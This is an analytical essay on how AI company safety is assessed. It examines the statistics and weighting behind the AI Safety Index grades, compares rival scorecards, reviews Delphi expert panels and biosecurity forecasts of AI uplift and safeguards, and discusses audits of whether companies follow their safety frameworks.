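The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, which is 0.11 below the published 2.66.

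Rounding can explain the gap, because the institute averages the underlying domain scores, and each letter only approximates one. The institute seems to round down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7). If the domain letters work the same way, Anthropic's true average could be anywhere from 2.55 to 2.90. All nine companies' published scores are higher than the averages of their letters, which is consistent with rounding down.

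Newspapers report the letter grades, which can depend on a few hundredths of a point. The index's best-known finding is that no company scored above a C+, but Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. The institute also stresses that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. The American company, xAI, was 0.05 points short of a D-. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, though one passage of the report still lists it as a C+.

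The choice of weights matters too. Safety frameworks count for a sixth of the overall score. Suppose an assessor who cares mainly about frameworks makes them count for half, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. Anthropic's other five letters average 2.52, so its score becomes

(½ × 2.7) + (½ × 2.52) = 2.61

This is barely higher than 2.55, because Anthropic's framework grade is close to its average. Meta gains the most, rising from 1.05 to 1.31. xAI overtakes Z.ai, but the top four stay in the same order. If existential safety counts for half instead, Anthropic drops to 2.05. So the ranking at the top is fairly robust, but the grade depends a good deal on what the grader thinks is important.

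### Whether the reviewers agreed

People outside the institute can't calculate how far the reviewers agreed because they don't have the individual grades. The published comments suggest that the reviewers sometimes disagreed. On governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. A reviewer who treats missing evidence as a failure will grade these companies lower than one who treats it as a clean record.

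Suppose, using invented numbers, that four reviewers grade a domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two steps on the scale. The standard error of their average is 0.7 / √4 = 0.35, or about one step. A company could then move from C+ to B- just because the institute had asked four different, equally qualified people. A strict reviewer lowers every company's grade in a domain, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades. But disagreements about particular companies can still change the ranking.

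Confidentiality may encourage reviewers to be frank. The institute could keep that benefit and still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. Until it does, readers have no good reason to draw conclusions from a change as small as OpenAI's.

Changes in the panel also make it harder to compare grades between editions. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, joined for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in that edition, although the company had weakened its pledge to pause in between. One reviewer said this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also praised the new framework's detail and its provision for outside review of risk reports, and they may have thought these improvements outweighed the weaker pledge. Trager may also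 have graded more generously, or the underlying score may have risen only slightly and crossed a grade boundary. We can't tell which explanation is right without the individual grades or fixed weights.

### What the grades measure

The overall grade covers much that has no bearing on whether a framework prevents a mass-casualty attack. It includes whether the company watermarks AI-generated images, whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company with excellent filters against biological misuse could lose marks on the survey and the endorsement.

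The index also omits how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, which the Future of Life Institute says it can't assess because companies rarely disclose it. This is a large omission, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters. The institute also can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviews several other scorecards and concludes that too little information about companies' internal practices limits them all.

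The current harms domain covers some outcomes, such as lawsuits and other incidents, but four of its nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the scoring method affected the results more than the choice of questions did. Rankings in the middle of the field were unstable. The benchmarks measured concrete harms reasonably well, but did much worse where harm depends on context or values. The institute treats benchmark results as a floor and says the domain probably understates the extent of harm.

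Critics have also questioned the panel. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, pointed out that several reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action. This is a fair criticism of the letter grades, since a worried panel will probably grade strictly and a more relaxed one might have given Anthropic a B+. It is a weaker criticism of the ranking, because worried reviewers can still tell a careful company from a careless one.

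Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download. It told Axios that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That may be an advantage for ordinary businesses, but an attacker can leave the controls out, so an index of protection against misuse should count open weights as a risk. The objection also doesn't explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks, because a company with open models can publish a framework as easily as any other company.

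### When rankings disagree

Scorecards can rank the same companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta just above Google DeepMind, but the July index and AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, put DeepMind well ahead.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard covers. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modeling risks and monitoring models after release, while DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also give credit for safety research and for the reports that companies publish with their models. When Meta first overtook DeepMind in July 2025, DeepMind similarly said that SaferAI's report did not account for all its safety efforts, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In SaferAI's previous edition, which covered more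 than the frameworks, DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta.

These rankings could all be accurate, since one company can write the better document while another does the better research. Both are different from preventing attacks, so an assessor who wants to know about Meta's safeguards has to examine them directly.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw his site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that more cautious designs would convey less. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant and got no answer. Readers can sensibly treat the AI Safety Index as mainly a collection of information too, since its evidence on the nine companies, which fills about 85 pages and is arranged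 by domain, is more useful than its grades.

Agreement among the three scorecards is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones would be, because one of them draws on the other two. The Future of Life Institute's own reviewers graded companies' safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and some evidence that SaferAI supplied. The Institute also took part of its evidence on existential safety from AI Lab Watch.

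### Nine companies are too few

The obvious test of the grades would be to check whether companies with better ones cause less harm. One could rank the companies by grade, rank them again by some measure of harm, and calculate the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

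SaferAI and the index have five companies in common and rank them in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Those two companies' ranks each differ by 1, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 / 120 = 0.9. This is a very high correlation, but with only five companies it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and ten of those would match SaferAI's ranking, or its reverse, at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a result 8% of the time.

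With nine companies, the correlation has to be at least about 0.7, positive or negative, to meet that standard. Few grades of any kind predict outcomes that well. If the true correlation between grades and safety were 0.5, the index would be quite useful, but a study of nine companies would fail to detect the correlation about three times out of four. A weak result therefore wouldn't show that the grades are worthless, either.

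The problem is worse for mass-casualty attacks. If no company's model has contributed to one, all nine companies tie at zero and researchers can't calculate a correlation. They could use a more common harm instead, but then they would need a reason to think that companies that prevent that harm also prevent mass-casualty attacks.

Even a strong correlation would not show what caused it. The three leaders are all American, rich and experienced. When asked which of these explains their grades, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said he was "not going to speculate" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). If the leaders also caused less harm, their money might be the reason.

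### Whether a grade changes what a company does

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) might reduce risk even if its grades are imprecise. It explains that competition can push companies to put profit before safety, and that the institute grades them to improve their incentives. For this to work, people whose opinions a company cares about have to notice its grade, the company has to change something in response, and the change has to make its models safer.

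Expert grading can be useful. Because most indicators stay the same between editions (35 of the 37 carried over from December 2025), a customer or regulator can compare companies and follow them over time. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Even if people ignore the grades, the survey can reveal new facts. The institute publishes the answers in full, and they include details about whistleblowing and outside testing that companies had not put in their own documents.

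There is little direct evidence that grades have changed any company's practice. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and argued that companies' growing participation showed that they cared, but he named no practice that a company had changed. Participation has also not grown lately, and xAI has stopped answering. Five of eight companies answered in December 2025, according to Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, compared with five of nine in July 2026.

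The scores of the six companies included in every edition don't settle the question. The earlier figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and December 2025 edition.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
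| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

Most scores rose after the first edition, perhaps because companies acted to improve their grades. Some of the rise may instead come from a change in method, since the first edition used 42 indicators and later ones used fewer. Companies were also writing the frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit, which may have raised their scores regardless of the grading. Since July 2025, Anthropic's score has barely changed and xAI's has fallen by almost half.

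Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved under pressure from grading. Its score has risen in every edition, and reviewers credited its fuller new framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and the threat of a fine is a good reason to write a better framework whether or not anyone grades it.

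Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them twice a year, which is evidence against the idea. Without the index they might have weakened the pledges further or sooner, but the grades gave them little reason not to, since Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01.

A similar project has had equally disappointing results. Researchers at Stanford score AI developers each year on how much they disclose, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that seven companies scored lower in 2025 than before. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. Among the six companies scored in both 2023 and 2025, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second to fifth and sixth. Changes in what the researchers measured may account for some of the decline, but public scores did not stop companies from becoming more secretive.

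Grades could even make matters worse. Customers may take a good one as a guarantee, although the scores "are not certifications" of how safely a model performs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Companies may also choose whichever improvements earn the most marks for the least work. On its website, the institute tells each company how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and publishing a whistleblower policy is much easier than running an uplift trial.

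The Future of Life Institute's dated recommendations for each company offer a way to test whether grades change what companies do. Researchers could count how many each company adopts before the next edition, leaving out any that a new law requires, and compare that rate with the rate for equally easy measures that the institute did not recommend. If companies adopted the recommended measures much more often, that would be good evidence that the index had changed their behavior, though not that the changes had made an attack less likely.

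## Running a Delphi panel

The AI Safety Index shows outsiders an average of its reviewers' grades, but not how far the reviewers disagreed. A Delphi panel is a survey that makes use of such disagreement. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers, usually over two or three rounds. The method came from RAND, an American research institute, in the 1950s. Dalkey, who helped invent it, describes it in *The Delphi Method* (1969).

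A Delphi panel could grade safety frameworks, as Alaga and colleagues suggested, but recent panels on AI have considered broader questions, such as which risks are worst and which laws would help. Some of their numbers look like estimates of how much safety measures reduce risk, so an assessor needs to know how the panels produce them.

### What each step corrects

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) followed the usual Delphi steps. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025.

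An organizer starts by choosing several experts, because a single adviser may be badly wrong, while the errors of many people partly cancel out. Dalkey argues for using the median, the middle answer when all are sorted by size. The median is at least as close to the truth as half of the answers are, because every answer on the other side of the median from the truth is at least as far off. In Dalkey's data, the average error kept falling as groups grew to 29 people, the largest size he tried.

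Adding panellists doesn't correct errors that they all share. If most panellists guess too high, their average will be too high. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) add in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that the apparent agreement can make people more confident in that average. An organizer therefore wants experts with different backgrounds. Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to the field. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

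Next, the experts give their first ratings anonymously, with written reasons. In a meeting, whoever talks most tends to sway the group, and Dalkey reports that how much people talk correlates very little with how much they know. Anonymity counters both this and the fear of contradicting a famous colleague. The reasons usually show when two experts disagree only because they read the question differently.

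The organizer then sends everyone a summary of the answers. The panellists never meet, so if one of them knows of an experiment that the others have missed, the others will hear about it only if the organizer passes it on. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, says that a good facilitator can dramatically improve a panel's chances of success. Saeri and colleagues sent their experts histograms of the ratings, the comments themselves, and summaries of the comments. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. Including the original comments was sensible, because a summary can easily omit the one remark that contains new evidence.

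In the next round, the experts revise their answers. Ideally, those with the weakest grounds change their answers the most. Dalkey found some sign of this in his experiments, where the size of a change depended on how far the first answer was from the truth as well as from the group's median. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time. This probably kept some busy people in the study, but an expert who clicked through without thinking would be indistinguishable from one who reconsidered and kept the same answers.

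Finally, the organizer needs to choose a rule for what counts as consensus before seeing the answers. Otherwise it is easy to find a rule that the answers happen to satisfy. Saeri and colleagues used five-point scales and required at least 90% of the ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be at the median.

Suppose 100 experts rate how responsible AI developers are for a risk. Eight give a 1 or a 2, 20 give a 3, 55 give a 4 and 17 give a 5. The median is 4, and 92 ratings are within one point of it, so the panel meets the first condition. It fails the second because only 55% chose the median. But the study's supplement sets the second threshold at 50%, and by that version the panel has reached consensus. Fixing a rule in advance is meant to prevent this ambiguity.

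The rule also affects where consensus appears. Among the ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks, 81% of those with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires more than half of the experts to choose 5, so the 50% condition is met automatically and the 60% condition almost automatically. The other condition is harder to meet, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are in range. Some of the agreement about extreme cases is probably real, but one can't tell how much from the percentages alone.

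Saeri and colleagues applied the consensus rule only to questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Their estimates of catastrophe are plain averages, and they report that the experts disagreed sharply about them.

### Why a fall from 21.5% to 12% is not an effect

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

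One of the 24 risks is that AI models will have dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from this risk at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. For weapons and cyberattacks, their average fell from 21% to 12%. Both estimates fell by over 40%, but that doesn't necessarily mean sensible safety measures would prevent that share of these catastrophes.

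Nobody knows which measures the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. If one expert was thinking of better filters and another of an international treaty, the average of their answers doesn't describe the effect of either. The team also says that it did not ask which mitigations would work.

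The wording also makes some fall in the estimates almost inevitable. A cost-effective measure has an effect by definition, so an expert who accepted the scenario had little choice but to lower the estimate. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, and every fall was statistically significant, but these results mostly show that the experts understood the question.

The comparison also puts safety frameworks in the wrong scenario. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had them in September 2025, so they are part of business as usual. An expert who thought they worked very well would have given that scenario a low figure, leaving less for new mitigations to reduce. A highly effective framework could therefore have made the fall between the two scenarios smaller.

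The 21.5% is a mean, and a few very worried experts can raise a mean a long way. If eight experts say 5% and two say 90%, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The category of weapons and cyberattacks combines states building autonomous weapons with lone attackers using a chatbot, so you can't work out from it the probability of a mass-casualty attack that a company's model helped to cause.

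The estimates for separate risks also shouldn't be combined into one overall probability, because the risks can overlap. For example, a biological attack planned with a model's help could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures for this reason. Even with mitigations, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴) only if the risks were independent.

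The numbers are still a useful record of what specialists worry about. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. A regulator deciding which parts of a framework to read first could reasonably start there.

### Two groups of experts on outside scrutiny

Policy panels come closer to asking what works. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, ran a three-round Delphi study for RAND in January and February 2025. They asked 24 experts in the United States about 11 categories of legal and policy measure that might lead people to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The experts favored voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions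 on who may do what among the least promising categories.

In 2024, Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts, who favored external scrutiny among 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. An audit is a form of external scrutiny, so the two groups seem to disagree about one of the main things that new laws add to safety frameworks.

Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in the questions. Uuk and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a measure would be effective. RAND's panel judged whether measures were desirable and feasible, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. An expert could believe that audits would catch dangerous mistakes but that Congress would never require them. She would then rate audits high in the first survey and low in the second without changing her mind.

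Feasibility can't be the whole explanation. RAND's panel was also unsure whether most of the measures were desirable, and it was not very optimistic that they would change behavior in ways that reduced the risk. The measures also differed, since a company can invite outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. The panels differed too. RAND recruited a small group of Americans who specialize in AI technology and policy, while Uuk and colleagues recruited specialists in several kinds of harm. Because the question, the measures and the people all differed, we can't say how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of the question, one panel would have to rate both the effectiveness and the feasibility of the same audit.

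Opinions about feasibility also go out of date quickly. Illinois's audit law came about a year and a half after RAND's panel met. The panel's doubts about Washington led Romanosky and colleagues to recommend looking to the states, so the law doesn't refute the panel. But it shows that at least one legislature found audits feasible, which matters to anyone citing the study as evidence against them.

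RAND's panel liked voluntary safety standards, the category closest to a company's own framework, but this is a weak endorsement of such frameworks. Voluntary standards are promising partly because nobody has to pass a law, and that has no bearing on whether companies will keep to them.

### Who answers, who leaves and who gives way

A panel's average describes the people who took part. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those invitees (20%) completed the survey. About 109 other experts nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. People who are alarmed about AI have more reason to spend hours on three rounds of questions, and the team says its volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

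A panel's estimate could be far off if the people who accept the invitation differ from those who ignore it. Suppose the 20% who accept put the chance of a catastrophe at 21% on average, while the 80% who ignore it would have said 8%. The average for everyone invited would then be (0.2 × 21%) + (0.8 × 8%) = 10.6%, about half of what the panel reports. The 8% is invented, and the people who ignored the invitation might be just as worried but busier. Organizers could find out by persuading a random sample of them to answer a single question.

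Experts also leave between rounds. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is quite good for such a long survey. But drop-out alone can produce agreement. Suppose 70 out of 100 experts rate a risk at 4 and the other 30 rate it at 1. If 21 of the 30 leave, the share who say 4 rises from 70% to 89%, even though nobody has changed their rating. A panel should therefore publish two sets of first-round answers side by side, one from the experts who left and one from those who stayed.

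Some of those who stay may give way to the majority, because the histogram shows which opinion is popular even when answers are anonymous. Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology in *Improving the Delphi process* and concluded that anonymous panels still put pressure on people to agree. They also warn that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status, though confidence is a poor guide to expertise.

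Moving toward the majority is often reasonable, because if 50 competent people disagree with you, you have probably missed something. But a reader may then count the final agreement as 51 separate judgements, when some of the later answers are partly copies of earlier ones. In a forecasting experiment, Bolger and colleagues tested whether revision helps. Group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved them. Frequent revision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a panel's answers improved much.

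RAND's experts grew more skeptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They may have learned from one another's reasons, or they may have deferred to pessimists who were more numerous or more confident. Learning is the more likely explanation if, in their comments, those who changed their ratings cited a specific argument they had not considered before.

### How accurate panels are when the answer is known

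Researchers can test the Delphi method on questions with known answers. In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues gave students at the University of California, Los Angeles, about 350 factual questions of the kind found in an almanac. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's answer more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

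*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments that compared Delphi panels with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi did better than averaging people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five comparisons, worse in one and about the same in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

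The Delphi procedure is sound, and it works better than a committee for questions like Dalkey's. But almanac questions suit it well because some of the students will partly remember the answers, and feedback can spread what they know. Nobody can recall the probability that a language model will contribute to a catastrophe before 2030, and if no panelist has relevant knowledge, three rounds of feedback can't spread it.

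Researchers have now tested forecasters directly on an AI question. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial with 153 novices to test whether language models from mid-2025 would help them with laboratory work related to building a virus. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They asked 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on general questions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

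| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about nine people across the two groups finished all three tasks, so the true rates could easily be several points higher or lower. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why the observed rate of 5.2% was so far below the forecast of 27%.

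The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and made the worst forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so Parry and colleagues are right to call the comparison between groups noisy, but the result is still a reason to be careful with panels that contain only specialists. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

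Experts have also underestimated what AI models can do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) asked experts when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The median answer was after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Experts underestimated how well models would do on this written test and overestimated how much models would help a novice in a laboratory, so no single correction, such as marking down every expert estimate of AI risk, would have fixed both forecasts.

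Forecasts of catastrophes are nearly impossible to check. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and testing this takes many events. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a deadly man-made epidemic at 0.3% per year and another puts it at 3%. A year without an epidemic favors the first expert by a likelihood ratio of only 0.997 / 0.97 = 1.03. After 25 such years the ratio would be about 2, so someone who initially thought both experts equally likely to be right would still give the second a one in three chance of being right.

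### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards, but their question was much better defined than one about "pragmatic mitigations". They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if certain safeguards were also in place.

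*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, describes the two parts of the package. Developers of the most capable models would have to keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

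Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that the package removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the new capability adds, or about 89%. Safety frameworks would account for only part of that reduction, because the experts were forecasting a world in which governments and companies had all acted together. An AI company can't make DNA suppliers check their customers, and it can't stop rivals such as Mistral from releasing their model weights.

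Forecasts of this kind can also overstate what the safeguards achieve. A world in which major governments require screening is probably one where they take biological threats seriously in other ways, with better disease surveillance and more careful laboratories. If an expert lowers the forecast partly because of those other differences, the 0.4% is a fair description of that world, but only part of the reduction comes from the safeguards.

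People may also exaggerate how much a hypothetical change would matter because someone has asked them about it. The two surveys provide a rough check. In the first, the median expert said that the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. By the time Parry and colleagues ran the second survey, o3 had done so, yet the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the second survey had different respondents and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but its forecast did not show the fivefold rise that the first survey predicted. If asking about safeguards exaggerates their effect in the same way, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is probably too large as well.

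Learning the result of the laboratory trial had a smaller effect. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also moved closer together. They had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial result, so some of the convergence may be conformity.

### What a better panel would ask

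A panel assessing whether a safety framework reduces risk should start with a specific safety measure. For example, it could assess the classifiers and account checks that a named company's framework requires for a model above its biological threshold, rather than "pragmatic mitigations". Every expert should read the same one-page description of those safeguards.

It also needs an outcome that someone will measure by a certain date. The Active Site trial suggests one. For that experiment, the organizers used some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. A later trial could add a third group whose models had the safeguards switched on. The panel could then answer a question like this:

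*In a trial that ends by 31 December 2027, what share of novices will complete all the core tasks with the safeguards off, and what share with them on?*

The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of how much the safeguards help, which can be checked against the trial's results. Completing laboratory tasks is only a proxy for carrying out an attack, but it can be observed.

The organizers should ask a randomly chosen half of the experts about the group with safeguards and the other half about the group without them. Saeri and colleagues had the same people rate both scenarios, and anyone who has just written 21% for a world without mitigations will feel that the next number should be smaller. Splitting the panel avoids this pressure because each expert rates only one scenario. The panel has to be larger, though, since differences between the two halves add noise.

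Afterwards, someone has to score the forecasts. A common method for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that safeguards will at least halve the novices' success rate, and another gives 55%. If the safeguards do this, the experts score 0.04 and 0.20. If they don't, the experts score 0.64 and 0.30, so the more confident expert loses more by being wrong than she gains by being right. One question is little evidence of who forecasts well, so a panel should include a dozen or more questions.

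The scores can then help with questions that have no answer yet. Parry and colleagues used a related method to identify the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. The median forecast among these 15 for a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. People who predict laboratory results well won't necessarily predict epidemics well, but their accuracy is a better reason to listen to them than their job titles are.

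A trial of this kind takes months to organize and eight weeks to run, and companies now release new models faster than that. A regulator who knew which forecasters had been right about the last three trials could ask them about the next model before its release, and run the full trial if the forecasters disagreed.

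## Checking whether the company does what the document says

A forecast of how well safeguards work assumes that the company has switched them on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone scoring Anthropic's policy during those months would have credited it for the classifiers, and the company would presumably have confirmed that they were working.

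A company can fail to follow its framework even when it intends to. Outsiders can compare the framework with what the company publishes, but only someone with access inside the company can find a broken filter.

### What outsiders can see

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to protect their model weights and to have outsiders test their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

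A company has good reasons not to describe its security in public, so a score of zero could mean that it protects its weights badly or that it protects them well and keeps quiet. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke about half of their promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 100 companies have good security and 15 of those publish evidence of it. Of the 85 silent companies, 35 have good security, so an assessor who started at 50% should lower her estimate for a silent company only to 41%.

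A promise to publish something is much easier to check. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the promised model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, and published one about six weeks later. TechCrunch reported at the time that an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI broke only its promise to report the tests. The missing card still mattered because nobody outside the company could tell whether it had run them.

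A law doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring algorithms to get a yearly independent audit for bias and post a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the results on the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits.

The students couldn't tell whether most of the other 373 employers were breaking the law or hardly any were. The law covers an algorithm only if it plays a large enough part in the hiring decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer that posts nothing may have no such algorithm, or may have decided that its algorithm doesn't count. A regulator who looked only at websites couldn't tell which was true either.

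AI companies have similar discretion, because most of a framework's duties begin only when the company decides a model has crossed a threshold. California's SB 53 can require a company to publish its framework and follow it. But a company that wrongly concludes its model is below the threshold will appear to comply, since it has done everything the framework requires for weaker models. To catch this mistake, an auditor needs the test results and must be willing to dispute the company's interpretation of them.

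### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

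AAL-1 matched the industry's best practice when the proposal appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few developers. It requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's own statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

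No audit possible today would therefore catch every company determined to mislead. If an auditor at AAL-1 asks whether a filter is running and receives a log showing that it is, the auditor has mostly established that the company says so. The check is still useful because companies make honest mistakes, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, and the auditor may be the first person to look at the log in months.

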